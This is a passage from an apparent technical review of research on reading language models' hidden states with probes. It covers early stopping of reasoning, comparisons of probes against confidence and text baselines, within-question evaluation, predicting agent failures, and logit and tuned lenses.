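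### Stopping without a stated answer

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by considering a stop whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To make training labels, they cut each trace at every such cue, asked the model for its final answer, and labelled the cue 1 if this forced answer matched the answer key. The probe is therefore trained under the same conditions in which it is used, and no second model has to find the intermediate answers. The probe reads the hidden states at the cue from two middle layers and the last layer.

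They trained one probe for each of three base models on MATH problems and used each probe unchanged on five benchmarks. The user chooses a confidence level c, and a higher c makes the system stop less readily. The table shows the accuracy of the full traces, then the accuracy and token savings at c = 0.95.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, full | With LYNX | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B, full | With LYNX | Tokens saved |
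|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0% | 78.8% | 40% | 95.2% | 93.7% | 26% |
| MATH-500 | 68.0% | 76.2% | 36% | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5% | 62.5% | 26% | 90.0% | 82.5% | 26% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.5% | 40.4% | 11% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% |

The small model often improved, but QwQ-32B lost accuracy on the two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME. With c = 0.8, it solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 21.

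The third model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, gained the most. Its GSM8K traces averaged 12,965 tokens, just below the limit of 13,000, and many reached the limit before giving an answer. With c = 0.98, the average fell to 1,046 tokens and accuracy rose from 65.0% to 85.5%. Much of this gain came from making the model answer at all. A much lower fixed limit, followed by a forced answer, might have achieved some of it, but Akgül and colleagues did not test one.

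On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the small model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its baseline even when the system removed 74% of the tokens. If reasoning adds so little on these questions, almost any stopping rule will do well, so the result is weak evidence of successful transfer from mathematics.

Akgül and colleagues state that conformal prediction limits the share of wrong exits to about 1 − c, but their formula limits missed opportunities to stop instead. It uses only the calibration cues where stopping was right and sets the cut-off so that a share c of them pass. A higher c would therefore make stopping easier. Their worked examples follow a different rule, in which the system stops only if the conformal set contains the label "safe" and not "unsafe". This rule becomes stricter as c rises, which matches the reported results.

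Even if the chance of a wrong stop were limited at each cue, the chance over a whole question could be much higher. If each unsafe cue has a 5% chance of triggering a stop, a trace with 20 such cues has a 64% chance of at least one wrong stop, assuming the cues are independent. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the threshold on new benchmarks weakens any guarantee further.

On multiple-choice questions, a system can skip the forced answer and use the option the probe predicts. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that, with this method, stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens.

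### Correct, unchanged or safe

A probe for stopping can have at least three targets. One is whether the current answer is right. Wu and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the answer will stay the same until the end of the trace. Dong and colleagues predict whether stopping is safe, meaning that it does not cause an error on a question the model would have got right by continuing. There are five possible combinations of current and final answers, depending on whether each is right and whether two wrong answers match, and the targets differ in three of them.

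| Answer now | Answer after full reasoning | Correct | Unchanged | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | No | No | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | No | No | Yes |

Models do sometimes reach a right answer and then give a wrong one later. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced answers at several points in the same trace. After GPT-OSS-20B gave a right answer, its later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME 2026 and 13.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Random sampling accounts for part of this, but in a separate test with repeated answers at each point, the average drop in accuracy from earlier to later points was still 1.2 percentage points larger than random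 variation would produce.

Wu and colleagues' "unchanged" label records whether a forced answer matches the final one, so it can be assigned without an answer key. Their linear probe reads the last layer's hidden states, averaged over each step of the reasoning and compressed to 256 numbers. They average the probe's scores over ten steps. In one example, a distilled Llama 70B model first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, with a score of 0.717. The score fell to 0.479 while the model rechecked the answer, then rose to 0.985 at step 41, when the model returned to the same answer. A threshold of 0.9 would have stopped the reasoning at that step.

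The threshold is set with Learn then Test. For this probe, the method is meant to control the risk that further reasoning would have changed the answer. Stopping on a wrong answer that the model would never have corrected counts as a success, so the guarantee does not cover correctness. The loss in the formula is actually the gap between the probe's score and the 0 or 1 label, which is close to the share of changed answers only when the threshold is near 1.

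On a test of only 50 questions from the same collection as the training data, the method saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without lowering accuracy. On AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, it saved at most 20%, and on MATH-500 it did no better than a fixed token limit. A probe trained on correctness was overconfident in both settings. Wu and colleagues attribute this to questions that the model never solves, however long it reasons. The "unchanged" probe transferred better to the new datasets, although its labels contained no information about the right answers.

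Dong and colleagues compared the "safe" and "correct" labels using a classifier that uses the model's forced answers and their probabilities instead of its hidden states. They allowed early stopping to lose at most 5% of all questions, counting a question as lost if only full reasoning would have got it right. For two Qwen3 models on mathematics, the "safe" label saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points more tokens than the "correct" label. The "safe" label lets the system stop early on questions the model will fail anyway, as the stopping label for image classifiers does. The "correct" label saved more tokens in three of the 15 combinations of model and task. None of the three labels measures whether the reasoning behind a right answer is sound.

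### Probes and output confidence

The main alternative to a probe is DEER, a rule based on output confidence. When the model generates a word such as "wait", DEER prompts it for a trial answer. The confidence is the geometric mean of the highest next-token probabilities at each token of that answer, and reasoning stops if the confidence exceeds a threshold. DEER needs no training, but every check requires generating extra tokens.

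In tests by Akgül and colleagues, whether DEER or LYNX did better depended on the model. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, DEER saved 59% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 69.1%, while LYNX with c = 0.8 saved 66% at 76.8% accuracy. For QwQ-32B, DEER was slightly better, saving 36% of the tokens at 94.3% accuracy, while LYNX with c = 0.9 saved 33% at 92.7%.

A November 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues is much less favourable to probes. They recorded one trace per question from each of five newer models and applied ten stopping methods to the same traces. They retrained two methods that read hidden states, Wu and colleagues' thought calibration and TERMINATOR, which uses a larger prediction module. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science.

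| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| Thought calibration | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |

For Qwen3.5-4B, thought calibration was less accurate than answering without reasoning. Token savings didn't make up for the errors. Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and token use in a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means matching a rule that uses hindsight to stop at the shortest tested reasoning length that gives a right answer. DEER scored 0.19 to 0.40, and thought calibration scored 0.02 to 0.24.

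This order reversed on programming tasks. Thought calibration was again less accurate than DEER, but it had a higher combined score for all five models. A trial answer in code can take thousands of tokens, while a probe reads states the model has already computed. Both methods still scored only about 0.1 or less on four of the models.

The two hidden-state methods failed mostly by stopping too early. Stricter thresholds might therefore have narrowed the gap, but the comparison reports only one setting for each method. The training data came entirely from mathematics, so the science and programming questions also test whether the probes transfer to other subjects. The results show that these probes can fail badly after retraining for a new model, but not that hidden states contain too little information for a good stopping rule.

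### Deciding before any reasoning

A system would save the most reasoning if it could tell in advance that a question needs none. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing stopping rules can do this in *The Zero-Step Thinking*. They replaced the model's reasoning with a ready-made sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and applied each rule once. If the score passed the threshold, the model answered directly. Otherwise, it reasoned as usual.

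The table gives accuracy and average tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe follows the design of Zhang and colleagues. Under the entropy rule, the model answers directly if the probabilities in a trial answer are concentrated on few tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 92.3%, 1,687 | 93.0%, 4,100 | 47.5%, 8,447 |
| Never reason | 87.6%, 268 | 78.0%, 781 | 19.2%, 688 |
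| Probe | 91.6%, 1,394 | 92.2%, 3,950 | 47.0%, 8,190 |
| DEER | 92.6%, 1,476 | 93.2%, 3,912 | 47.0%, 8,269 |
| Entropy | 92.2%, 1,505 | 92.6%, 3,871 | 48.0%, 6,693 |

All three rules kept accuracy close to that of full reasoning, but most of the savings were small. Tan and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand after seeing the results, so a real system would probably do worse. The best threshold varied unpredictably between tasks and models.

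The scores were often poorly calibrated for predicting whether a direct answer would be right. The probe's ECE was 0.13 on MATH-500 and 0.53 on GPQA Diamond, while DEER's was 0.19 and 0.35. Rules based on prompting a model to say whether it needs to reason were mostly less reliable. One always had the model continue, so it never shortened the reasoning.

Even skipping the reasoning did not shorten the 32-billion-parameter model's traces on MATH-500. They averaged 3,550 tokens without reasoning and 3,462 with it, because the model sometimes restarted its working inside the answer. Nguyen and colleagues also found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers after very early stops, but in almost none of GPT-OSS-20B's. A fair count of the tokens saved must therefore include those in the answer.

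### The fixed token limit

A stopping rule should also beat the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues tested this on 15 combinations of model and task, allowing each method to lose at most 5% of the questions. A fixed limit saved 20.5% of the tokens on average, and their trained classifier saved 22.7%. Rules that rely on a single signal, such as confidence or repeated answers, saved less than the fixed limit in 13 of the 15 cases. A signal that is sometimes strong when the answer is wrong needs a strict threshold to keep losses within 5%, so it seldom stops a trace early.

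The averages combine tasks with very different savings. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the classifier saved 50.6% and the fixed limit 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the classifier saved only 19.2% and the fixed limit 33.4%. The four models tested there fail 18 to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions even with full reasoning. A fixed limit shortens every long trace on these failed questions, which cannot lose any correct answers because the models already get them wrong.

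*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares hidden-state probes with a baseline that cuts each trace at a fixed share of its length, between 50 and 95%. The probes did better at every setting, including on datasets outside their training data, and the gap was largest on AIME 2025. This baseline differs from a fixed token limit, which leaves short traces whole and cuts the most from the longest. The baseline also cannot be used in practice, because a system does not know a trace's length until the trace ends.

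The best method can also depend on the overhead of checking. Dong and colleagues' classifier needs a trial answer at up to 14 points. This adds only 0.8 to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens if the system can reuse its cached keys and values. If the system must resend the earlier text each time, the classifier's advantage on mathematics disappears once a resent token costs about 3 to 8% as much as a generated one. A probe on the hidden states avoids these repeated requests.

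Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark and applied them to another. In 18 of 44 pairs of tasks, the rules exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought every pair below the limit.

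## Testing whether the hidden states add anything

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting anything about how the model handles a particular question. Hard questions are often long, use rare words or come from recognisable sources, and a classifier can learn these cues from the question alone. A researcher should therefore hold out whole questions, compare the probe with predictors that don't use hidden states, and measure how much adding the hidden states improves those predictors. The strictest test is whether the probe can distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, since the question's difficulty is the same for both.

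### Splitting by question

Putting answers to the same question in both the training and test data usually inflates the score, but it can also lower it. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that stores each example as two nearly identical rows with opposite labels. After a random split of the rows, the training set often contained a test row's near-copy with the opposite label, and the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 24%. Splitting by example raised the accuracy to 56%.

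Some leaks are hard to spot. In Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe that ranks candidate answers picked one of the best candidates 67% of the time. Kirin then found that 195 maths items shared IDs across the split, because the IDs came from row numbers. Without those items, the rate was 63%.

Error bars must also account for the dependence between answers to the same question. Kirin estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, which gives wider and more accurate intervals than resampling individual answers.

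### Simpler predictors

The obvious baseline for a probe is the model's output confidence, and studies differ on whether probes beat it. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* outperformed the entropy of the next-token probabilities by 0.13 to 0.31 in AUROC. P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked about its own answer, was a stronger baseline. The probes beat it by 0.04 to 0.05 on two small Gemma models but only roughly matched it on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

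On questions about financial documents, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.79 for the probe and 0.66 to 0.73 for P(True). The probe's score still correlated with correctness after controlling for every confidence measure. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states had no consistent advantage over confidence in predicting whether code would pass its tests. They tested six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text.

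Sometimes the output contains the information, but the model's decision rule discards it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" in all 1,200 cases, although the conclusion followed in only half of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data.

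The model's output scores also separated valid from invalid conclusions, even though its answers did not. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. This difference was larger for valid conclusions but always favoured "yes", and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead over this difference was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the AUROCs were 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the difference.

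Villuri and colleagues also tested the more common case, in which a model writes its own answer, and found that ten features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes on new data. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length also scored higher than two probes in all 20 runs.

A classifier given only the text checks for such cues more broadly. It usually uses TF-IDF, which counts words or short character sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) combines 200 such features with the lengths of the question and answer, and reaches AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.59 when predicting whether the model will endorse its answer, change it, or get its second attempt right. This rules out simple word cues, though a more capable reader might still find other cues in the text.

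Difficulty is harder to measure, because a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) found that probes applied before the model answers reflect a model-specific difficulty that differs systematically from human judgments. A baseline built on human ratings can therefore miss some of the difficulty for the model.

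*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines. The simplest uses TF-IDF, and the most demanding also includes the question's subject and the difficulty the dataset's author expected. On 784 factual questions, a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, which is within the noise. For obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

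Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result. On two sets of trivia questions, its probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points. Qwen3-1.7B graded all the answers, including Llama's, so grading errors may affect the comparison. Kazei also points out that the probe's score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of four options, which slightly favours the probe even when the hidden states contain nothing useful. That could explain a margin of a point or two, but not one as large as Llama's.

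### Removing prompt length

Instead of comparing a probe with a baseline, a researcher can remove the baseline's information from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, did this for 444 programming tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made one attempt at each task, and the probe read the last token of the prompt. Longer task descriptions tend to belong to harder tasks, so for each number h_j in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line on the prompt length L and kept the remainder:

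h_j′ = h_j − (α_j + β_j L)

Di Cicco fitted the lines on training tasks only and then trained a new probe on the remainders. The new probe had an AUROC of 0.911, compared with 0.931 for the probe on the unchanged hidden states, so most of the signal remained. Prompt length alone gave 0.754.

The labels are a weaker point. The model could write at most 768 tokens per attempt, and only 15.8% of first attempts passed. At least 138 of the 374 failed attempts hit the limit, so "wrong" often meant that the model ran out of tokens. Running out of tokens may be easier to predict from the task description than a programming mistake is.

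This method removes only the linear effect of prompt length. Two tasks of equal length can have very different difficulty, and the probe can still use that difference. Di Cicco had only one attempt per task, so he couldn't check whether the probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

The same method overturned a second result. When the model tried to repair code that had failed, its hidden state seemed to change in a different direction for successful repairs than for failed ones. The directions estimated from random halves of the 236 cases were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. After Di Cicco removed the effects of the type of error, the length of the failed code and the growth of the prompt, the similarity fell to 0.14, no higher than with shuffled labels.

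### Cuts and labels in Kirin's study

Kirin applied nearly all of these checks to one model, Ouro, and corrected several errors in their own earlier work. Ouro is a looped model, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin mainly studied the version with 2.6 billion parameters. The probe takes 24,576 numbers as input, drawn from three layers on all four loops and averaged over the tokens so far.

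The main task uses synthetic logic questions. The model reads facts and if-then rules, then decides whether they make a given statement true, make it false or leave it open. Ouro answered each question four times and was supposed to end each answer with a line starting "FINAL ANSWER". Kirin at first cut the text just before that line and described the probe as reading the model before it answered. On 680 questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.763, compared with 0.652 for text length and the model's confidence.

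A later audit found that the cut came too late in 56% of the answers checked. In these, the model had already written the correct conclusion in its reasoning, for example "Therefore, the statement is True", before repeating it in the final line. A probe could get these cases right by recognising a finished answer instead of predicting one. In other cases the cut came too early, because the model wrote an empty answer line before it began to reason.

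The GSM8K arithmetic problems had a different leak. Kirin had cut the text where the correct number first appeared, to keep that number out of the probe's input. But the label depends on the same number, so the position of the cut depended on the label.

Many of the GSM8K labels were also wrong. Kirin stopped each answer after 224 tokens, and with that limit 60.6% of answers to a new set of 600 problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Under the original rules, 747 of the 2,400 answers were right but labeled wrong. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to predict which answers will be long.

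### What 48 tokens reveal

Kirin then generated responses to 599 new logic questions and had the probe read only the first 48 tokens of each. This cutoff was the longest at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, a rule that did not use correctness. The test excluded responses that stated an answer within those 48 tokens. The remaining excerpts were all the same length, so the probe could no longer use length to predict correctness.

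A further test used 1,164 harder questions. This time, the baseline included six properties of each question: prompt length, the number of proof steps, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. The correct option would be unknown for a new question, so this baseline is stricter than any a working system could use.

| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states | Both | Gain, with 95% interval |
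|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164 | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| 1,164 | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The hidden states appear to add a lot when the baseline is token confidence alone. Once the baseline also includes the question features, it predicts correctness about as well as the hidden states do. Combining the two works somewhat better than using either alone, so a probe can add information without beating the baseline. But the interval for this improvement includes zero, and the result depends on details as small as how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions into groups. Over 31 random ways of breaking ties, the interval excluded zero 16 times.

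In the first two rows, "both" equals the hidden states alone because the combined classifier was flawed. It compressed all its inputs together, which gave the few confidence features almost no weight beside the 24,576 hidden-state values. For the last row, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the other features. A gain measured with the flawed method is therefore only the difference between two separate predictors.

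Kirin also tested whether a classifier given only the visible text could do as well as the probe. On the 599 questions, the probe scored 0.758, TF-IDF scored 0.641, and DeBERTa, a moderately sized language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens, scored 0.770. On the harder questions, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than the probe on both sets, so testing only one text baseline can be misleading.

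The comparison also depends on how answers are labeled. Ouro sometimes kept writing after its answer and gave another one. Counting its first answer instead of its last changed only 77 of 1,745 labels, but DeBERTa's AUROC on the 599 questions fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose to 0.777. The test set had 45 wrong answers under the old labels and 29 under the new ones, so a few changed labels could shift AUROC a lot.

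### Two answers to the same question

AUROC compares pairs consisting of a right and a wrong answer, and most such pairs come from different questions. If λ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are tied.

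In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) points out that λ is zero when a dataset has one answer per question, as many do. Even a high AUROC then can't show whether a probe distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same question. For 192,315 answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave to maths problems, Bulut predicted whether each was correct from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the answer.

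Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that reads the first four tokens of reasoning, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. Over all problems, the AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it was 0.496, and it stayed near 0.5 at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem does a little better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. Bulut trained it on hidden states with each problem's average subtracted, so that only differences between attempts remained. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, most of the signal came from three problems with few failures. On two of these, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as if the model had skipped the reasoning.

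Kirin's within-question result is stronger. The test set for the harder logic questions contained 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, from 43 questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs, with a 95% interval of 64 to 83%. For token confidence and the question features, the rate was 52%. Over all 237 such pairs in the data, the probe's rate was 71%, always using a probe that had not been trained on the question.

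The signal seems to come largely from timing. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying toward a wrong answer, which resembles what Bulut saw on two problems. The same signal is present in the visible text, from which TF-IDF ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly and DeBERTa 72%, so the hidden states add little here.

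| Model and task | Tokens read | AUROC over all questions | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, maths | 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Ouro, harder logic questions | 48 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Ouro, GSM8K | 96 | 0.632 | 0.53 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, same logic questions | 32 | 0.653 | 0.57 |

The within-question intervals in the last two rows include 0.5, so these tests are inconclusive. Ouro makes few errors on GSM8K, and Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a sibling of the main model, gave a final answer to the logic questions less than half the time. The evidence for a within-question signal in Ouro therefore comes from one model and one type of puzzle.

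How much this matters depends on how the predictor is used. A system that sends hard questions to a larger model can rely on difficulty alone, but one that stops a failing attempt or picks the best of several answers has to tell attempts at the same question apart. Zhang and colleagues' probes, which read intermediate answers much later in the reasoning, may do this better than probes of the first few tokens. Bulut predicts that comparing attempts at the same problem would substantially shrink the reported advantage of Zhang and colleagues' probes too, but has not run those tests.

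### Failures of agents

The same problem is more serious for agents, which work through a task in many turns and use tools such as a code editor. In October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied several collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks. More than 99.9% of the pairs used to calculate the usual AUROC consisted of attempts at different tasks or by different models. On 80,036 programming runs, a predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts by the same model at the same task had an AUROC of 0.945.

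The hidden-state test used two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. Linear probes were trained on the last token after one, three, five and ten turns, at four layers. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one of the Qwen probes, with an AUROC of 0.551, was statistically distinguishable from guessing.

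The probes could still recover the length of the run so far almost perfectly, and they could also identify which software project the task came from. Across tasks, length was the better predictor. For Laguna, a baseline of three length features beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 AUROC, depending on the turn. Within tasks, the length baseline was also at chance. The experiment was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more for Laguna, but not a weaker signal.

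Prediction may improve after more turns. On runs by older Llama 3 models, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In another collection, with 17 models, failures were harder to predict for stronger models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These models differ in many ways besides strength, so the reason is uncertain.

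### Using the signal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see whether stopping likely failures would let an agent solve more tasks with the same number of tokens. Their monitor reads the agent's first five turns but not its hidden states. Adding it to a system that already chose promising tasks made no measurable difference. In simulations with better monitors, stopping runs began to help when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million.

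Information about difficulty was much more useful. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks when the system favoured tasks that another model had found easy and that used few tokens, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The system relied on each task's average token use from the full recordings, which wouldn't be available for new tasks, so the real benefit would be smaller.

Kirin's probe did help with abstention. When the system kept the 70% of logic answers that the probe rated highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by length and confidence. This probe's input runs up to the final-answer line and often includes the conclusion, so it can help decide whether to trust a finished answer but does not forecast whether the model will be right.

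The 48-token probe did not measurably improve abstention once the system had all four answers and could check whether they agreed. Among answers that agreed with all the others, the probe still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong. The probe's advantage is that it is available before the answers are finished.

Simple features did about as well as the probe at choosing one of four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the answer had a final line chose a right one 35 times, mostly by avoiding answers that never reached a conclusion. When Kirin repeated the test on 32 questions where every answer reached a conclusion, the probe was right 27 times and the simple selector 24 times,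 too small a difference to be conclusive.

Kirin could not use the signal to improve the model's answers. Seven ways of choosing a steering direction gave no consistent improvement. One used a small added network trained by trial and error to raise the success rate. On 12 new tasks, the model succeeded 47.9% of the time with this network, 45.8% with a random direction and 43.8% without steering.

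Other interventions did no better. Copying the computation partway through and disturbing the copies found a correct answer less often than sampling more answers (61% against 75%), though this was tested on only four tasks. Extra loops helped overall, but using the probe to choose which questions got them worked no better than choosing at random. Kirin's best guess is that training never linked the outcomes a probe predicts to the directions in which the hidden states can be pushed, so creating that link would take further training. Two small training experiments didn't create it, but they were too limited to rule out that training could.

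## How the signal differs between model families

The hidden states also add more information beyond output confidence, or beyond the text of the question, in some models than in others. Two papers from 2026 compared model families and got opposite results for Llama 3.2 3B. Carmichael found almost no signal in it, while Kazei found a much stronger signal in it than in two Qwen models.

A probe can score low because the model lacks the information, or because the probe is designed to detect it in the wrong form. The second can happen easily, as an older method for reading intermediate layers shows.

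### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer, works reasonably well on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the lens fails on several similar models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

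The logit lens treats everything the remaining layers would add as zero. If those layers shift every hidden state in much the same way, the output matrix expects that shift and misreads a state without it. Layers can also store the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

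Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ, but not the model, to match the final layer's probabilities as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues got much better predictions this way in every family they tested. The intermediate layers of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT already contained usable predictions.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a tuned lens corrected a faulty reading at the last layer of a Qwen model but not of a Gemma model. The choice of lens can also change which tokens early layers seem to predict. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports mostly very common tokens under the tuned lens but mostly rarer ones under the logit lens.

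### Loss that confidence does not explain

Carmichael tests whether a hidden state can reveal a bad prediction when the output probabilities give no warning. For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, he records the next-token loss, the highest next-token probability p_max, and the length ‖h‖ of the hidden state. He then fits the formula

expected loss = β₀ + β₁ p_max + β₂ ‖h‖

and labels a token 1 if its loss is higher than expected and 0 otherwise.

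Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 at two positions, and the hidden states have the same norm. At the first position that token does come next, so the loss is 0.1. At the second, a token with a probability of 0.01 comes next, so the loss is 4.6. The formula predicts the same loss for both, say 0.5, so the first is labelled 0 and the second 1. A linear probe can tell the two apart only if the hidden state contains information beyond p_max and ‖h‖.

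The final score is a partial correlation. Carmichael converts the probe's scores, the losses and the two controls to ranks. He then subtracts the controls' predictions from the scores and the losses, and correlates what is left. A correlation of 0 means the probe adds nothing to the controls, and 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the remaining variation that the probe accounts for, so 0.26 corresponds to about 7%.

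On the smallest GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after these controls. Controlling for p_max caused nearly all of the drop. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and between 44 and 76% for individual models. A probe that correlates strongly with the loss before the controls may therefore mostly measure the model's output confidence.

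The controls could be made stricter by adding the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which depends on the whole distribution rather than just the top value and also requires no hidden states. When Carmichael added it, the score fell from 0.289 to 0.211 for GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B. He counts scores of 0.15 or less as a "collapse" of the signal, because probes with shuffled labels or too little data score in that range. With entropy as a control, the signal in Qwen 2.5 7B would also count as collapsed.

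A second test also controls for the prediction of a small neural network trained to estimate the loss from the last layer's hidden state. About half of GPT-2's score remains, so its middle layers contain some information that this network could not recover from the last layer.

### The Pythia models

The strongest evidence about architecture comes from Pythia, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same text, with the same vocabulary and similar settings. The last column adds the small network's prediction to the controls.

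| Model | Layers | Heads | Width d | Partial correlation | With the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed from training text | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
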